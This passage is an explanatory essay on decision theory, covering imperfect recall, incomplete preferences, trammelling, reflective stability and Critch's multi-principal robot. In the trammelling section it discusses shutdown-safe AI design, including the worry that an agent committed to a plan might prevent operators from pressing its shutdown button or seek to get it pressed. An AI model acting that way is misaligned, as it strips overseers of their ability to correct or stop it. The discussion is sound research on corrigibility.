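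Letting the driver randomise doesn't remove the conflict. The best plan he can make in the bar is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. Under that plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at an exit he gives a probability of 60% to its being the first. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing, to apply from here on, the best one is 1/3. The only plan he would not want to change at an exit is to exit with probability 5/9, and it is worth about 1.19, against 1.33 for the plan he made in the bar. Since the story has no unknown state, a plan with a higher expected payoff dominates one with a lower, so maximising expected payoff at the exit leads the driver to a dominated policy.

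Piccione and Rubinstein examine a possible solution. The driver at an exit might treat his action at the other exit as already fixed by the plan, and ask only whether to depart from the plan this once. If he assigns a 60% probability to being at the first exit, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. They prove that an optimal plan always passes this test. They find the assumption that his other action is fixed attractive, but in general no more compelling than the assumption that whatever he decides now he will decide again.

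It isn't even clear what updating means for him. The figure of 60% is based on how often he would be at each exit if he made the trip many times. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that first assigns a probability to each complete trip and then divides it equally among the exits on that trip. With perfect recall, the two rules agree and both reduce to Bayes' theorem. Here they differ, and the second can lose him money. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, all three exits look the same, and he always drives on. Under the second rule, he thinks at every exit that he is equally likely to be on either road. At each exit, somebody offers him a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. He always accepts, which means he bets twice on the long road and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip.

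Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit differ but careful analysis finds no inconsistency between them. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they had aimed to show that the usual model of imperfect recall has serious weaknesses. There is less to dispute about what the driver should do, since they had already written in their original paper that committing to the plan that is best at the outset is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

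They also give a reason why the usual methods don't fit the driver at the exit. "I am at the second exit" is not a state in Savage's theory, because whether he gets there depends on what he did at the first. But in the bar he is comparing whole policies, and the description of the facts doesn't include his location. The complete class theorem applies to that comparison, provided that he is also allowed to mix policies at the start.

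## An agent with incomplete preferences: the loss function

The inspector and driver examples both started with numbers for the outcomes. Shipping a faulty machine had a loss of 10, reaching home was worth 4, and the rest of each example concerned chances and plans. Taking the loss function as given is natural in a statistical problem, but less so in an argument that every sensible agent acts like a Bayesian, because an agent with a number for every outcome has already compared each outcome with all the others.

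### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the complete class theorem cannot show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated behaviour, because it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, always likes X at least as much as Z. Preferences based on a numerical loss have both properties, because numbers can always be ordered by size. Thornley argued that other results do not establish the claim about dominated behaviour either. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms without reference to dominated behaviour, while Dutch books constrain an agent's beliefs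 but not its preferences.

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because it can lack a preference in two ways. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. This is a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better.

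Equal utilities cannot represent a gap in preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of somebody who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

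According to a standard argument, gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. It can keep A+ or give it up for a choice between A and B. It may give up A+, since it does not prefer A+ to B, and then take A, since it does not prefer B to A. It then has A when it could have had A+. But its preferences permit this outcome without requiring it. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that gives up A+ must then take B.

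The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming, and it works out in advance what it will do at each. Suppose the rule forbids A because A+ was available earlier, and the only other option left, C, is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A+. Both options are therefore worse than A+, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A+.

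### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered arguments for the missing axioms. For transitivity, he used the money pump argument against circular preferences. For completeness, he argued that an agent that cannot rank two goods has no preference that would make it refuse to swap them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete such a circle. He said that adding these two arguments to the complete class theorem gives the kind of theorem that Thornley claims does not exist.

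Thornley replied that his rule blocks the swaps. He also pointed out that ruling out circles is not enough for transitivity, because an agent might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. Another commenter tried to exploit this agent by first letting it choose freely between X and Z. If it takes Z, it will then pay a penny to move up to Y and another penny to reach X. Thornley answered that an agent that foresees the trades will take X at once. The commenter noted that the agent would even pay a penny to do so, although it might have been content with Z if no trades followed. The agent would then be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another it prefers.

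Yudkowsky said that he cared about whether the agent was dominated, not whether some utility function could represent it. He asked for a concrete case, with the agent's actions under different observations, in which the agent was neither dominated nor describable as a Bayesian. Without one, he thought, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which has no preferences and so falls outside every theorem. Thornley said that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, and he explained where Wald's proof would fail for an agent with incomplete preferences. The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its risks, and it gets the prior from a hyperplane that separates such points. Those coordinates require a single utility for each outcome, which an agent with incomplete preferences does not have. Yudkowsky still wanted an example described by behaviour rather than by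 a list of preferences, and they did not settle on one.

### Two scores and no exchange rate

An agent with incomplete preferences might score every outcome on two criteria and refuse to trade one off against the other. It prefers one outcome to another only if the first is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. Consider A+ = (4, 0), A = (3, 0), B+ = (0, 4) and B = (0, 3). The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but it has a preferential gap between either version of A and either version of B.

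On Monday the agent can have A+ or B, and it takes B. On Tuesday it can have A or B+, and it takes A. Neither choice is dominated, and a utility function can explain each choice separately. Give the first criterion a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w. Then B is optimal on Monday if 3(1 − w) is at least 4w, so w must be at most 3/7. A is optimal on Tuesday if 3w is at least 4(1 − w), so w must be at least 4/7. An observer who saw only one day could find weights that fit that day's choice, but no weights fit both choices.

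If the two days are unrelated, the agent has wasted nothing. But suppose the scores add up. The agent then has four plans for the two days.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total | Optimal when the weight on the first criterion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | (7, 0) | at least 4/7 |
| A+ | B+ | (4, 4) | between 3/7 and 4/7 |
| B | B+ | (0, 7) | at most 3/7 |
| B | A | (3, 3) | never |

The agent's total is (3, 3), and (4, 4) dominates it. An agent that picked at random each day would get (3, 3) one time in four.

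An agent that looks ahead and applies Thornley's rule to the totals avoids this. When it takes B on Monday, it turns down (7, 0) and (4, 4). On Tuesday, A would bring its total to (3, 3), which is worse than the (4, 4) it turned down, so it takes B+ and ends at (0, 7). That plan is optimal for any w up to 3/7, the same weights that explained its choice on Monday. The rule made the two choices consistent even though the agent never adopted any weights.

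Memory without foresight would have been enough in this case, though not in general. Suppose the agent takes B on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it must exchange B for either A or something worse than A. Both options are worse than the A+ it turned down, so the rule forbids both. An agent with complete preferences can also be left with only options worse than one it turned down, if it doesn't know what choices are coming.

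The table has a weight for every undominated plan because Wald's proof works for this agent, with a fixed list of losses in place of a single fixed loss. Thornley's chain of failures starts from an agent that doesn't assign a number to each outcome, but this agent assigns two. A policy is a point with one coordinate for every combination of state and criterion. If the agent judges gambles on each criterion by their expected score, using coins to choose between policies makes the set of available policies convex, and a hyperplane through an undominated policy gives the weights.

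So Yudkowsky's view holds within a single decision problem, at least for agents with a finite list of criteria. A two-score agent that plans Monday and Tuesday together and avoids dominance acts as if it had complete preferences. But the weights apply only to that plan, and the agent may act on different ones in the next problem, just as the inspector's implied prior could change from one contract to the next. The theorem rules this out only if the agent treats both problems as one. A commenter on Thornley's essay suggested thinking of such an agent as rolling a die before a game to pick the utility function it will use throughout. An agent that rolled the die again each day could end up with (3, 3).

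Some critics replied to Thornley that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so an agent following his rule has complete preferences for every purpose that matters. This fairly describes what the agent did on Monday and Tuesday, but it is a risky basis for predicting what the agent will do later. An observer who inferred from the total of (0, 7) that w is at most 3/7 would expect the agent to choose B over A+ if it faced the same two days again as a new problem, but the agent might choose A+.

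### When chance picks the menu

Suppose now that a fair coin decides which one of the two choices the agent will face. On heads, the agent chooses between A+ and B, and on tails, between A and B+. It plans to take B on heads and A on tails. It could instead plan to take A+ on heads and B+ on tails.

If the agent compares the plans one coin result at a time, it finds a gap between B and A+ on heads and a gap between A and B+ on tails, so it has no reason to switch. If it compares the overall chances, it finds that the original plan gives an even chance of A or B, while the other plan gives an even chance of A+ or B+, which is clearly better. Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should look at the overall chances. They defend the principle that an agent must prefer a gamble that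 offers the same chances of better outcomes. They reject the rival principle that an agent need not rank one gamble below another if the first is sure not to end in an outcome the agent likes less.

The complete class theorem gives different results under the two principles. If the agent looks at the chances, its original plan has an expected score of (1.5, 1.5) and is dominated by the alternative, which has (2, 2). These scores are half the totals in the table, so every undominated plan again fits a single pair of weights. If the agent must compare heads with heads and tails with tails, its original plan is undominated. The hyperplane then gives a separate weight to each combination of coin result and criterion, and the weights describe somebody who cares mainly about the second criterion on heads and mainly about the first on tails. This agent counts as a Bayesian only if a Bayesian's tastes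 may depend on which state is true.

*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that tastes of this sort result from dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms for subjective expected utility. A convex set of expected utilities replaces the single one, and each may value outcomes differently in different states. At least one must combine a prior with a utility that is the same in all states. To ensure that the set can consist entirely of such pairs, Nau has to strengthen another axiom, which concerns how far the agent's preferences may vary with the state.

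### Petersen on trammelling

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the defence of gaps from small examples to all finite decision trees. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Petersen starts from a rule for single choices in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences must not form a cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. On this view, rational preferences need not be complete or, therefore, transitive.

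Under Bradley's rule, the agent first strikes out every option it likes less than another. Then it strikes out any remaining option that it ranks equal to one it has struck out. Suppose it prefers A+ to A, is indifferent between A and C, and has a preferential gap between A+ and C. It strikes out A because it prefers A+, and then C because it ranks C equal to A. For decisions in several steps, Petersen adds that the agent must not pick, from the plans still acceptable, one it likes less than an earlier alternative. This requirement is close to Thornley's rule, but it applies to plans under uncertainty as well as to sure outcomes.

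With this addition, the agent is invulnerable whether it plans afresh at every step or reasons backwards from the end. Backward reasoning with Bradley's rule alone is not enough, because it compares options only at the point the agent has reached. The result for the agent that plans afresh requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards, a condition that the result for backward reasoning does not need.

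An agent might be able to avoid dominated plans only by losing its gaps. Petersen calls this *trammelling*, where repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may take until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen thinks this does not happen when the agent knows the decision tree, or has probabilities for the parts it doesn't know, although the case rests on a conceptual argument and not a proof. For example, the agent that totals its scores over Monday and Tuesday may take any of the three undominated plans. If it takes B on Monday, it must take B+ on Tuesday, but only because it is carrying out the plan it chose.

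Some trammelling does occur when the agent discovers options it had never thought of. Suppose it chooses B over A+, believing the choice is final, and then learns that it can exchange B for A. To avoid ending up with something worse than the A+ it turned down, it must keep B, even though it has no preference between A and B. Petersen proves that such discoveries don't narrow the agent's choice if they only offer another chance at outcomes it had already considered. If they add new outcomes, the agent can still choose among any that are mutually incomparable and that no other outcome beats.

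Petersen also proves a limit on how many options the agent can lose in this way. The limit assumes that outcomes fall into separate groups, with all outcomes comparable within a group and none comparable across groups. The two-score agent violates this assumption if (4, 4) is a possible outcome, because (4, 4) is comparable with both (4, 0) and (0, 3), which are not comparable with each other. In that case the limit does not apply to this agent, but the result about unbeaten outcomes still does.

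Trammelling matters for AI because it bears on Thornley's proposal for building systems that let people shut them down. Such a system would have gaps between outcomes that differ in when somebody presses the shutdown button, so it would not spend effort to hasten or prevent the press. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that agents with gaps follow dominated strategies. Petersen thinks their argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it prefers. Suppose an agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. The agent that looks one step ahead would refuse the first swap and never reach A+. An agent that sees both swaps coming can plan for A+ or stop at B, but it will not keep A.

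One commenter found this worrying in itself, because the agent will switch between options it doesn't rank to avoid waste. If nobody presses the button in A and A+ but somebody does in B, the agent now has a reason to get the button pressed temporarily.

Wentworth raised a broader objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at time zero. For shutdown, he cared about what the agent does, and an agent committed to a plan in which nobody presses the button might well stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps alone would not make a system safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. But an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B has not shown that it prefers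 B to A+, since it might pick A+ if it faced the same options again.

Petersen's example of behaviour that no complete ranking predicts uses the same two choices as the two-score agent, without the scores. The agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both results. It may end with A and A+, with B+ and A+, or with B+ and B. Indifference between A and B+ can't explain this, because A would then be better than B, as B+ is. A+ would be better still, so the agent would never end with B+ and B. Another commenter answered that a complete agent could have produced any one of these results, so designers who want that behaviour could simply build one. That works if they want one particular result. If they want an agent that is willing to end with any of the three, and stays willing when one of them gets slightly better, they need gaps in its preferences.

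### Building utilities state by state

Even the two-score agent starts with a number for each criterion. Demski's *Complete Class* tries to derive these numbers with the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. That theorem requires preferences among gambles to be complete and transitive and to satisfy the independence axiom, which Hammond derived from his decision trees. Preferences must also be continuous, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Demski applies the theorem separately in each state to get a utility for every action in every state, and Wald's argument starts from these utilities.

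The inspector doesn't have to say how a delay to a safe machine compares with an accident from a faulty one, because the two occur in different states. But the prior then loses much of its meaning. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities fix the order of outcomes and the relative distances between them but not the unit, and because the utilities are derived separately in each state, each state can have its own unit. If the inspector writes the accident as a loss of 10, following her one free test is optimal for fault probabilities between 4.8% and 44.4%. If she writes it as a loss of 2, the same as the delay, the range becomes 20% to 80%. The policies and the dominance relations between them are the same in both versions. Her "probability" of a fault is therefore a product of how likely the fault is and how much she minds it, and separating the two requires a further assumption about how losses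 compare across states.

Once testing causes delays, a single state can contain both kinds of loss. She might test a faulty machine, ship it anyway and have an accident. Then she does have to compare delays with accidents within that state. If she can't, her preferences there are incomplete, and Demski's derivation fails at the first axiom.

Demski then sketches how to weaken two of the axioms. For independence, he includes the result of a coin toss in the state, so that heads and tails are different states. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but, when a toss gives Z on tails, would rather have Y than X on heads. Choosing Y is worse on heads and no different on tails, so that choice is dominated. A requirement to avoid dominated choices can therefore replace the independence axiom. For continuity, Demski uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato that derives utilities from separable preferences. Preferences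 are separable when the agent's ranking of what happens in some positions does not depend on what happens in the others. Without continuity, some of the utilities may be infinitely larger than others.

In Demski's example with two worlds, a coin toss between the two risky actions dominated the cautious one. If heads and tails are states, however, the toss no longer dominates, because it yields 1 in some states where the cautious action yields 2. For the theorem to hold, a good result on heads must be able to make up for a bad one on tails. The agent must therefore rank whole coin-dependent plans within each world, and comparing results one state at a time does not provide that ranking. Pivato's theorem can turn such a ranking into numbers, but the agent must already have it.

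Neither step concerns completeness or transitivity, so Demski's derivation replaces the assumption of a loss function with the assumption of a complete ranking in every state. His observation that the theorem "is actually about compromising between different preference relations" is more useful against Thornley. He also notes that the proof does not require those relations to belong to states. They could belong to people with different interests, or to the criteria of a single agent. This applies to the two-score agent, which has weights because it has a complete ranking on each criterion, though not overall.

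### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a forum post from April 2026, aims to derive a utility function without first assuming that the agent has preferences. There are finitely many outcomes, and each available action leads to a *lottery*, which gives each outcome a known probability. A *scenario* is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action. The post calls an agent *consequentialist* if this list alone determines which action it takes, or the probability that it takes each one. This definition includes some odd agents, such as one that always takes the first action and one that takes the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

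The other condition concerns succession. A retiring leader must choose a successor, who will face one of several scenarios. The chances of the scenarios are known and do not depend on who is chosen, so each candidate amounts to a lottery for the leader. A candidate might produce the same chances of outcomes in every scenario as the leader would. A leader is *reflectively stable* if, whenever there is such a candidate, the leader's choice leads to the same overall chances as appointing that candidate. The theorem states that a consequentialist is reflectively stable in all possible successions if and only if it maximises expected utility, breaking any tie by maximising a second utility, then a third, and so on until the tie is broken.

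A leader who tosses a fair coin between A+ and B shows how the proof works. In one succession, the successor is certain to face that choice, in one of two equally likely scenarios. The first candidate would toss a coin in both scenarios, giving a 1/2 chance of A+. The second would toss a coin in one and take B in the other, giving a 1/4 chance. Stability requires the leader to choose the first candidate. In another succession, the successor faces the choice only half the time and otherwise gets B. The first candidate would take A+ whenever possible, giving a 1/2 chance, and the second would toss a coin, giving a 1/4 chance. Stability now requires the leader to choose the second candidate. But the leader sees the same list both times, a 1/2 chance and a 1/4 chance of A+ with B otherwise, and a consequentialist must respond to it in the same way, so the coin-tosser is not reflectively stable.

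An agent that always takes B over A+ and A over B+ also fails, if it cares about getting better outcomes. Suppose a fair coin decides which of these two choices the successor faces. A candidate who acts like the leader offers an even chance of A or B, while another candidate offers an even chance of A+ or B+. To be stable, the leader would have to choose the first candidate and settle for the even chance of A or B. This is the opaque sweetening case again, except that the leader is choosing a successor instead of a plan.

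The general proof considers every direction in which a stable leader could have shifted the chances of outcomes but didn't. It shows that these directions all lie on one side of a hyperplane, whose normal vector gives the utilities. Wald's geometry is similar, but he derives a prior from given losses rather than utilities from given chances.

This improves on starting with a loss function, but the consequentialism condition already excludes Thornley's agent. His rule makes the agent's choice between A and B+ depend on whether it has turned down A+. Two agents with the same options but different pasts may therefore act differently, which violates the condition. The theorem assumes that an agent ignores the options it has rejected, whereas Thornley defended gaps by arguing that a sensible agent would take those options into account.

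The condition also means that outcomes cannot record the agent's own actions. The leader must be stable in every scenario that one can build from the outcomes, so any action must be able to lead to any outcome. If "the inspector held the machine" were part of an outcome, there would have to be a scenario in which shipping the machine is certain to lead to having held it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) notes that a utility function can depend on the whole history of an agent's situations and actions, and that preferences over actions can be useful for safety. An agent with such preferences can maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense, but the succession theorem does not show that it must.

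The post also acknowledges that its setting is far from that of real agents, since people rarely choose their own successors, just as they rarely face money pumps. The hope is that something similar applies to thinking, if choosing a thought or a plan now is like choosing the agent that will act on it later. But the post notes that thinkers have to work out the chances themselves instead of being given a list of lotteries, that they may care which thoughts they have, and that thinking changes what they expect to observe.

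An agent can be unstable without losing anything by its own standards. *Reflective stability*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result that is good enough. A satisficer will approve of a successor like itself, but it may also approve of a maximiser, whose results are good enough as well. It is therefore not stable, yet neither choice of successor is a mistake by its own standards. Similarly, if the two-score agent's successor will face only the choice between A+ and B, the agent has no objection to a successor that takes either one, and either choice leaves it undominated.

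Instability could still matter over many successions. An agent with gaps in its preferences may hand over to another agent with gaps or to one with fixed weights, whereas the theorem implies that an agent that maximises expected utility keeps its behaviour. If each handover carries some fixed chance of a move to fixed weights, the gaps will eventually disappear, even though no agent chose a dominated option. The time this takes depends on how the agents choose among successors they find equally acceptable, which the theorem does not cover.

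## An AI serving two people who disagree: weights that shift with the evidence

The agent with two scores judged outcomes on two criteria but had only one set of beliefs about the odds. A machine that works for two people may have to serve two sets of values and two sets of beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a version of the complete class theorem for such a machine acting over many steps. A follow-up by Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, added a small experiment. In both papers, the people who own the machine take the place of the states in Wald's theorem.

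### Two principals and one policy

A *principal* is someone the machine acts for. Each principal has a utility function and a model of the machine's surroundings. The model gives probabilities for the initial state, the effects of each action and what the machine will observe. The principals agree on the possible actions and observations and on the number of steps, but they may disagree about any of these probabilities. The machine's policy depends on its full record of observations and actions.

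Each principal judges a policy by its expected utility under their own model, so every policy has a pair of expected utilities. One policy dominates another if neither principal expects less from it and at least one expects more. The machine can choose among policies at random before it starts, so the pairs form a convex region and Wald's separating-line argument applies as before. Every undominated policy therefore maximises w × (first principal's expected utility) + (1 − w) × (second principal's expected utility), for some weight w between 0 and 1.

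### Splitting a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The robot sees whether the cake is red or green before it decides. Neither owner cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other thinks.

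An even split is worth 20 to each. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. In effect, they have each bet their half of the cake on its colour, and both prefer this bet to the split.

Leaving out randomised plans, the robot has nine ways to respond to the two colours, and five of them are undominated.

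| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Optimal when Alice's starting weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 94.7% |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 | 81.8% to 94.7% |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 18.2% to 81.8% |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 5.3% to 18.2% |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 5.3% |

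A simpler design would average the two beliefs and maximise a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities. This robot would do the same thing whichever colour it saw, because the colour doesn't change what cake is worth to anybody. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake evenly, and the bet dominates that. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Apart from ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3, the robot can avoid dominance only by giving one person everything regardless of colour. Using each owner's own beliefs doesn't help if the weights stay fixed. Critch proves that such a robot cannot carry out the bet, and that whatever it does is worse than the bet for at least one owner.

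Weights of zero cause the same problem here as priors of zero did for the inspector. Suppose Alice is certain of red. A robot that gave her all the weight might award her the green cake too, although she would expect to lose nothing by letting Bob have it. Critch avoids the problem by calling a policy Pareto optimal unless another is better for both principals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the usual, stricter definition but still allows zero weights, so one direction of its theorem fails in cases like this.

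### Why the weights move

Alice works out her expected utility by averaging over what the robot might see. She multiplies her probability of red by what she expects after red, and adds the same product for green. Bob does likewise with his own probabilities. The robot's action after red therefore affects only this part of the total:

w × (Alice's probability of red) × (her expected utility after red) + (1 − w) × (Bob's probability of red) × (his expected utility after red)

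The robot's choice after red doesn't affect its choice after green, so it maximises the part for red separately. With equal starting weights, the multipliers are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, which gives Alice 90% of the weight. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an even split.

With more steps, the probability of a series of observations is the product of the probabilities of each one, given the earlier observations and the robot's actions so far. So after each observation, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave the observation. The robot's actions don't change the weights, because both principals know the policy and agree on how likely it makes each action. Critch's theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it maximises the sum of the principals'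 expected utilities under the updated weights after every possible record, with each principal's expected utility calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

Even a mild disagreement can shift the weights a lot over time. Suppose the robot gets a new cake every day and the owners add up their daily utilities. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and they start with equal weights. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. The robot splits the cake evenly as long as the ratio is between 1/2 and 2, so it shares while the numbers of red and green cakes differ by at most one. Once red is ahead by two, the ratio is 2.25 and Alice gets whole cakes until the lead drops to one. After seven red cakes and three green ones, she has about 84% of the weight.

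### A Bayesian about who is right

Critch's proof combines the two principals' problems into one. In the combined problem, a hidden coin with chances w and 1 − w decides whether the world follows Alice's model or Bob's, and outcomes are worth what they are worth to the person whose model it follows. The Pareto optimal policies for Alice and Bob are exactly the optimal policies for this single problem. The weights are now the probabilities that each person's model is right. Multiplying each weight by the probability its model gave to an observation, then rescaling the weights so they sum to one, is Bayes' theorem.

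The robot is therefore as-if Bayesian, provided that the state includes whose model is right and the loss can depend on this. Giving Alice the cake has a utility of 30 if she is right and 0 if Bob is. Without the hidden coin, no single fixed loss explains the bet satisfactorily. An observer who treated the two colours as the states and assigned one utility to each division of the cake would have to conclude that the robot is indifferent between giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob. But an indifferent robot would be equally willing to give Bob the red cake and Alice the green one, a plan worth only 3 to each of them.

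Critch calls the coin a fiction because it ties how the world works to which goals are correct. Alice and Bob keep their values whatever colour the cake is, and neither thinks a red cake proves that Alice's appetite is more important. But he suggests that a person who acts on several such outlooks at once might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

The starting weight depends on the units of Alice's utilities, so it isn't really a probability that she is right either. If she multiplied her utilities by ten, to 0, 200 and 300, the robot would have to start with a tenth of the previous ratio of her weight to Bob's to behave in the same way. An observation changes that ratio by a factor that does not depend on the units, so the updating has a clearer meaning than the starting weight.

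### People in place of states

Demski's *Complete Class* gets from Wald's theorem to Critch's by changing one part at a time. Replacing states with people and removing observations gives a proof that a Pareto optimal collective choice maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Demski notes that this is close to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* lists Harsanyi's assumptions. There is a given set of people, and some states of the world are better for a person than others. Expected utility describes what is better for each person and what is better overall. If one state of the world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The conclusion is utilitarian in form, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, so it doesn't imply equal treatment. Demski compares this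 with the complete class theorem, which doesn't determine the prior.

Putting the observations back gives Critch's result. When the principals have the same beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch says that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes shared beliefs.

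Demski half-jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem". Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to decide which policies will achieve them. Under futarchy, someone who bets badly loses money but keeps an equal vote, whereas Alice and Bob stake their votes. Demski points out that staking votes can be strictly better by the participants' own expectations.

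### The loser's complaint

For the inspector, a dominating policy was at least as good whatever the facts were, but the cake bet is better only in each owner's opinion. Whatever the colour, one of them ends up with 30 and the other with 0, when each could have had 20. No shared belief would make both want the bet, because Alice needs the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it below 1/3.

Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes impossibility results about combining preferences to it. When people differ in both tastes and beliefs, the two disagreements may cancel, so they favour the same option for conflicting reasons. One remedy is to respect a unanimous preference only if people also agree about the relevant probabilities. Under a condition of this kind, the group's beliefs and its utilities are each a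 weighted combination of the members'. The averaging robot combines them this way, so what counts as waste in Critch's framework is acceptable under this weaker requirement.

The complaint gets stronger the longer the robot runs. If 60% of the daily cakes really are red, red's lead keeps growing and Bob eventually gets no cake. rk, a commenter on *Complete Class*, asked whether people with unusual preferences and crazy beliefs would end up having their preferences ignored. Demski said they would, and that this might be too harsh. Each person also has only one weight, so somebody who is wrong about cakes loses influence over everything else the robot does. Demski thought a realistic system should probably treat different subjects separately.

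Demski replies that people wouldn't want to bet away their whole share, and that the others wouldn't want to punish somebody who did. How much they bet depends on their utilities. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere, and each owner's utility were the logarithm of their share, it would give each of them a share equal to their current weight. With the original 90% beliefs and equal starting weights, Alice would get 90% of a red cake and Bob 10%. Bob's share could become very small after many bad predictions, but it would reach zero only if something happened that he had thought impossible.

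Bob is also safer if he admits that he could be wrong. If he gives a 10% chance to Alice's model of the daily cakes, the probability he assigns to any run of colours is at least a tenth of hers. If their weights start equal, his weight can then never fall below 1/11. With a weight of 1/11, he still gets no cake when the only choices are none, half and all, but he would keep some influence over decisions that matter a lot to him and little to her.

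In the comments, Demski sketches a "libertarian" defence of letting people bet away all their influence. If a rule stops them, they will look for ways around it, and if the system gives influence back to the losers, they have less reason to form their beliefs carefully. On the other side, Demski argues that a person who gets nothing from the system has no reason to cooperate with it.

Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan that the theorem is "simultaneously a negative result", because it shows a conflict between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly. People will share a machine only if they expect more from it than from their best alternative. If Alice and Bob could each expect 22 from a robot of their own, they would turn down the even split and accept the bet. But the bet attracts them because they disagree, and whichever of them is wrong will be worse off for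 it. Critch would like principals to share information before they agree, a step the papers leave out.

Strictly, the theorem applies only once such sharing no longer changes the principals' beliefs. It assumes that they know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and still disagree. Critch doubts that people often reach this point. In his experience, longer discussion of a lasting disagreement always reveals some confusion or difference in information.

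The rule also depends on honest reports of what the principals believe, and a principal can gain by lying. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to think red and green are equally likely. She still gets the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, she now has 36% of the weight instead of 10%, which is enough for half the cake. By her real beliefs, lying raises her expected utility from 27 to 29. This contradicts a referee in the NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), who thought the rule removed the temptation to cheat because principals gain by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch had already listed incentives for honesty among the problems left to solve. Another referee doubted that people would accept a Pareto optimal plan at all if it were unfair to them.

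### Holding the owners to the deal

The theorem requires a robot that remembers all its observations and actions and can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Critch's robot does this by storing random numbers before it acts. Without those stored numbers, a forgetful robot could, like the agent that had to go left twice or right twice, have undominated policies that are not optimal under any weights.

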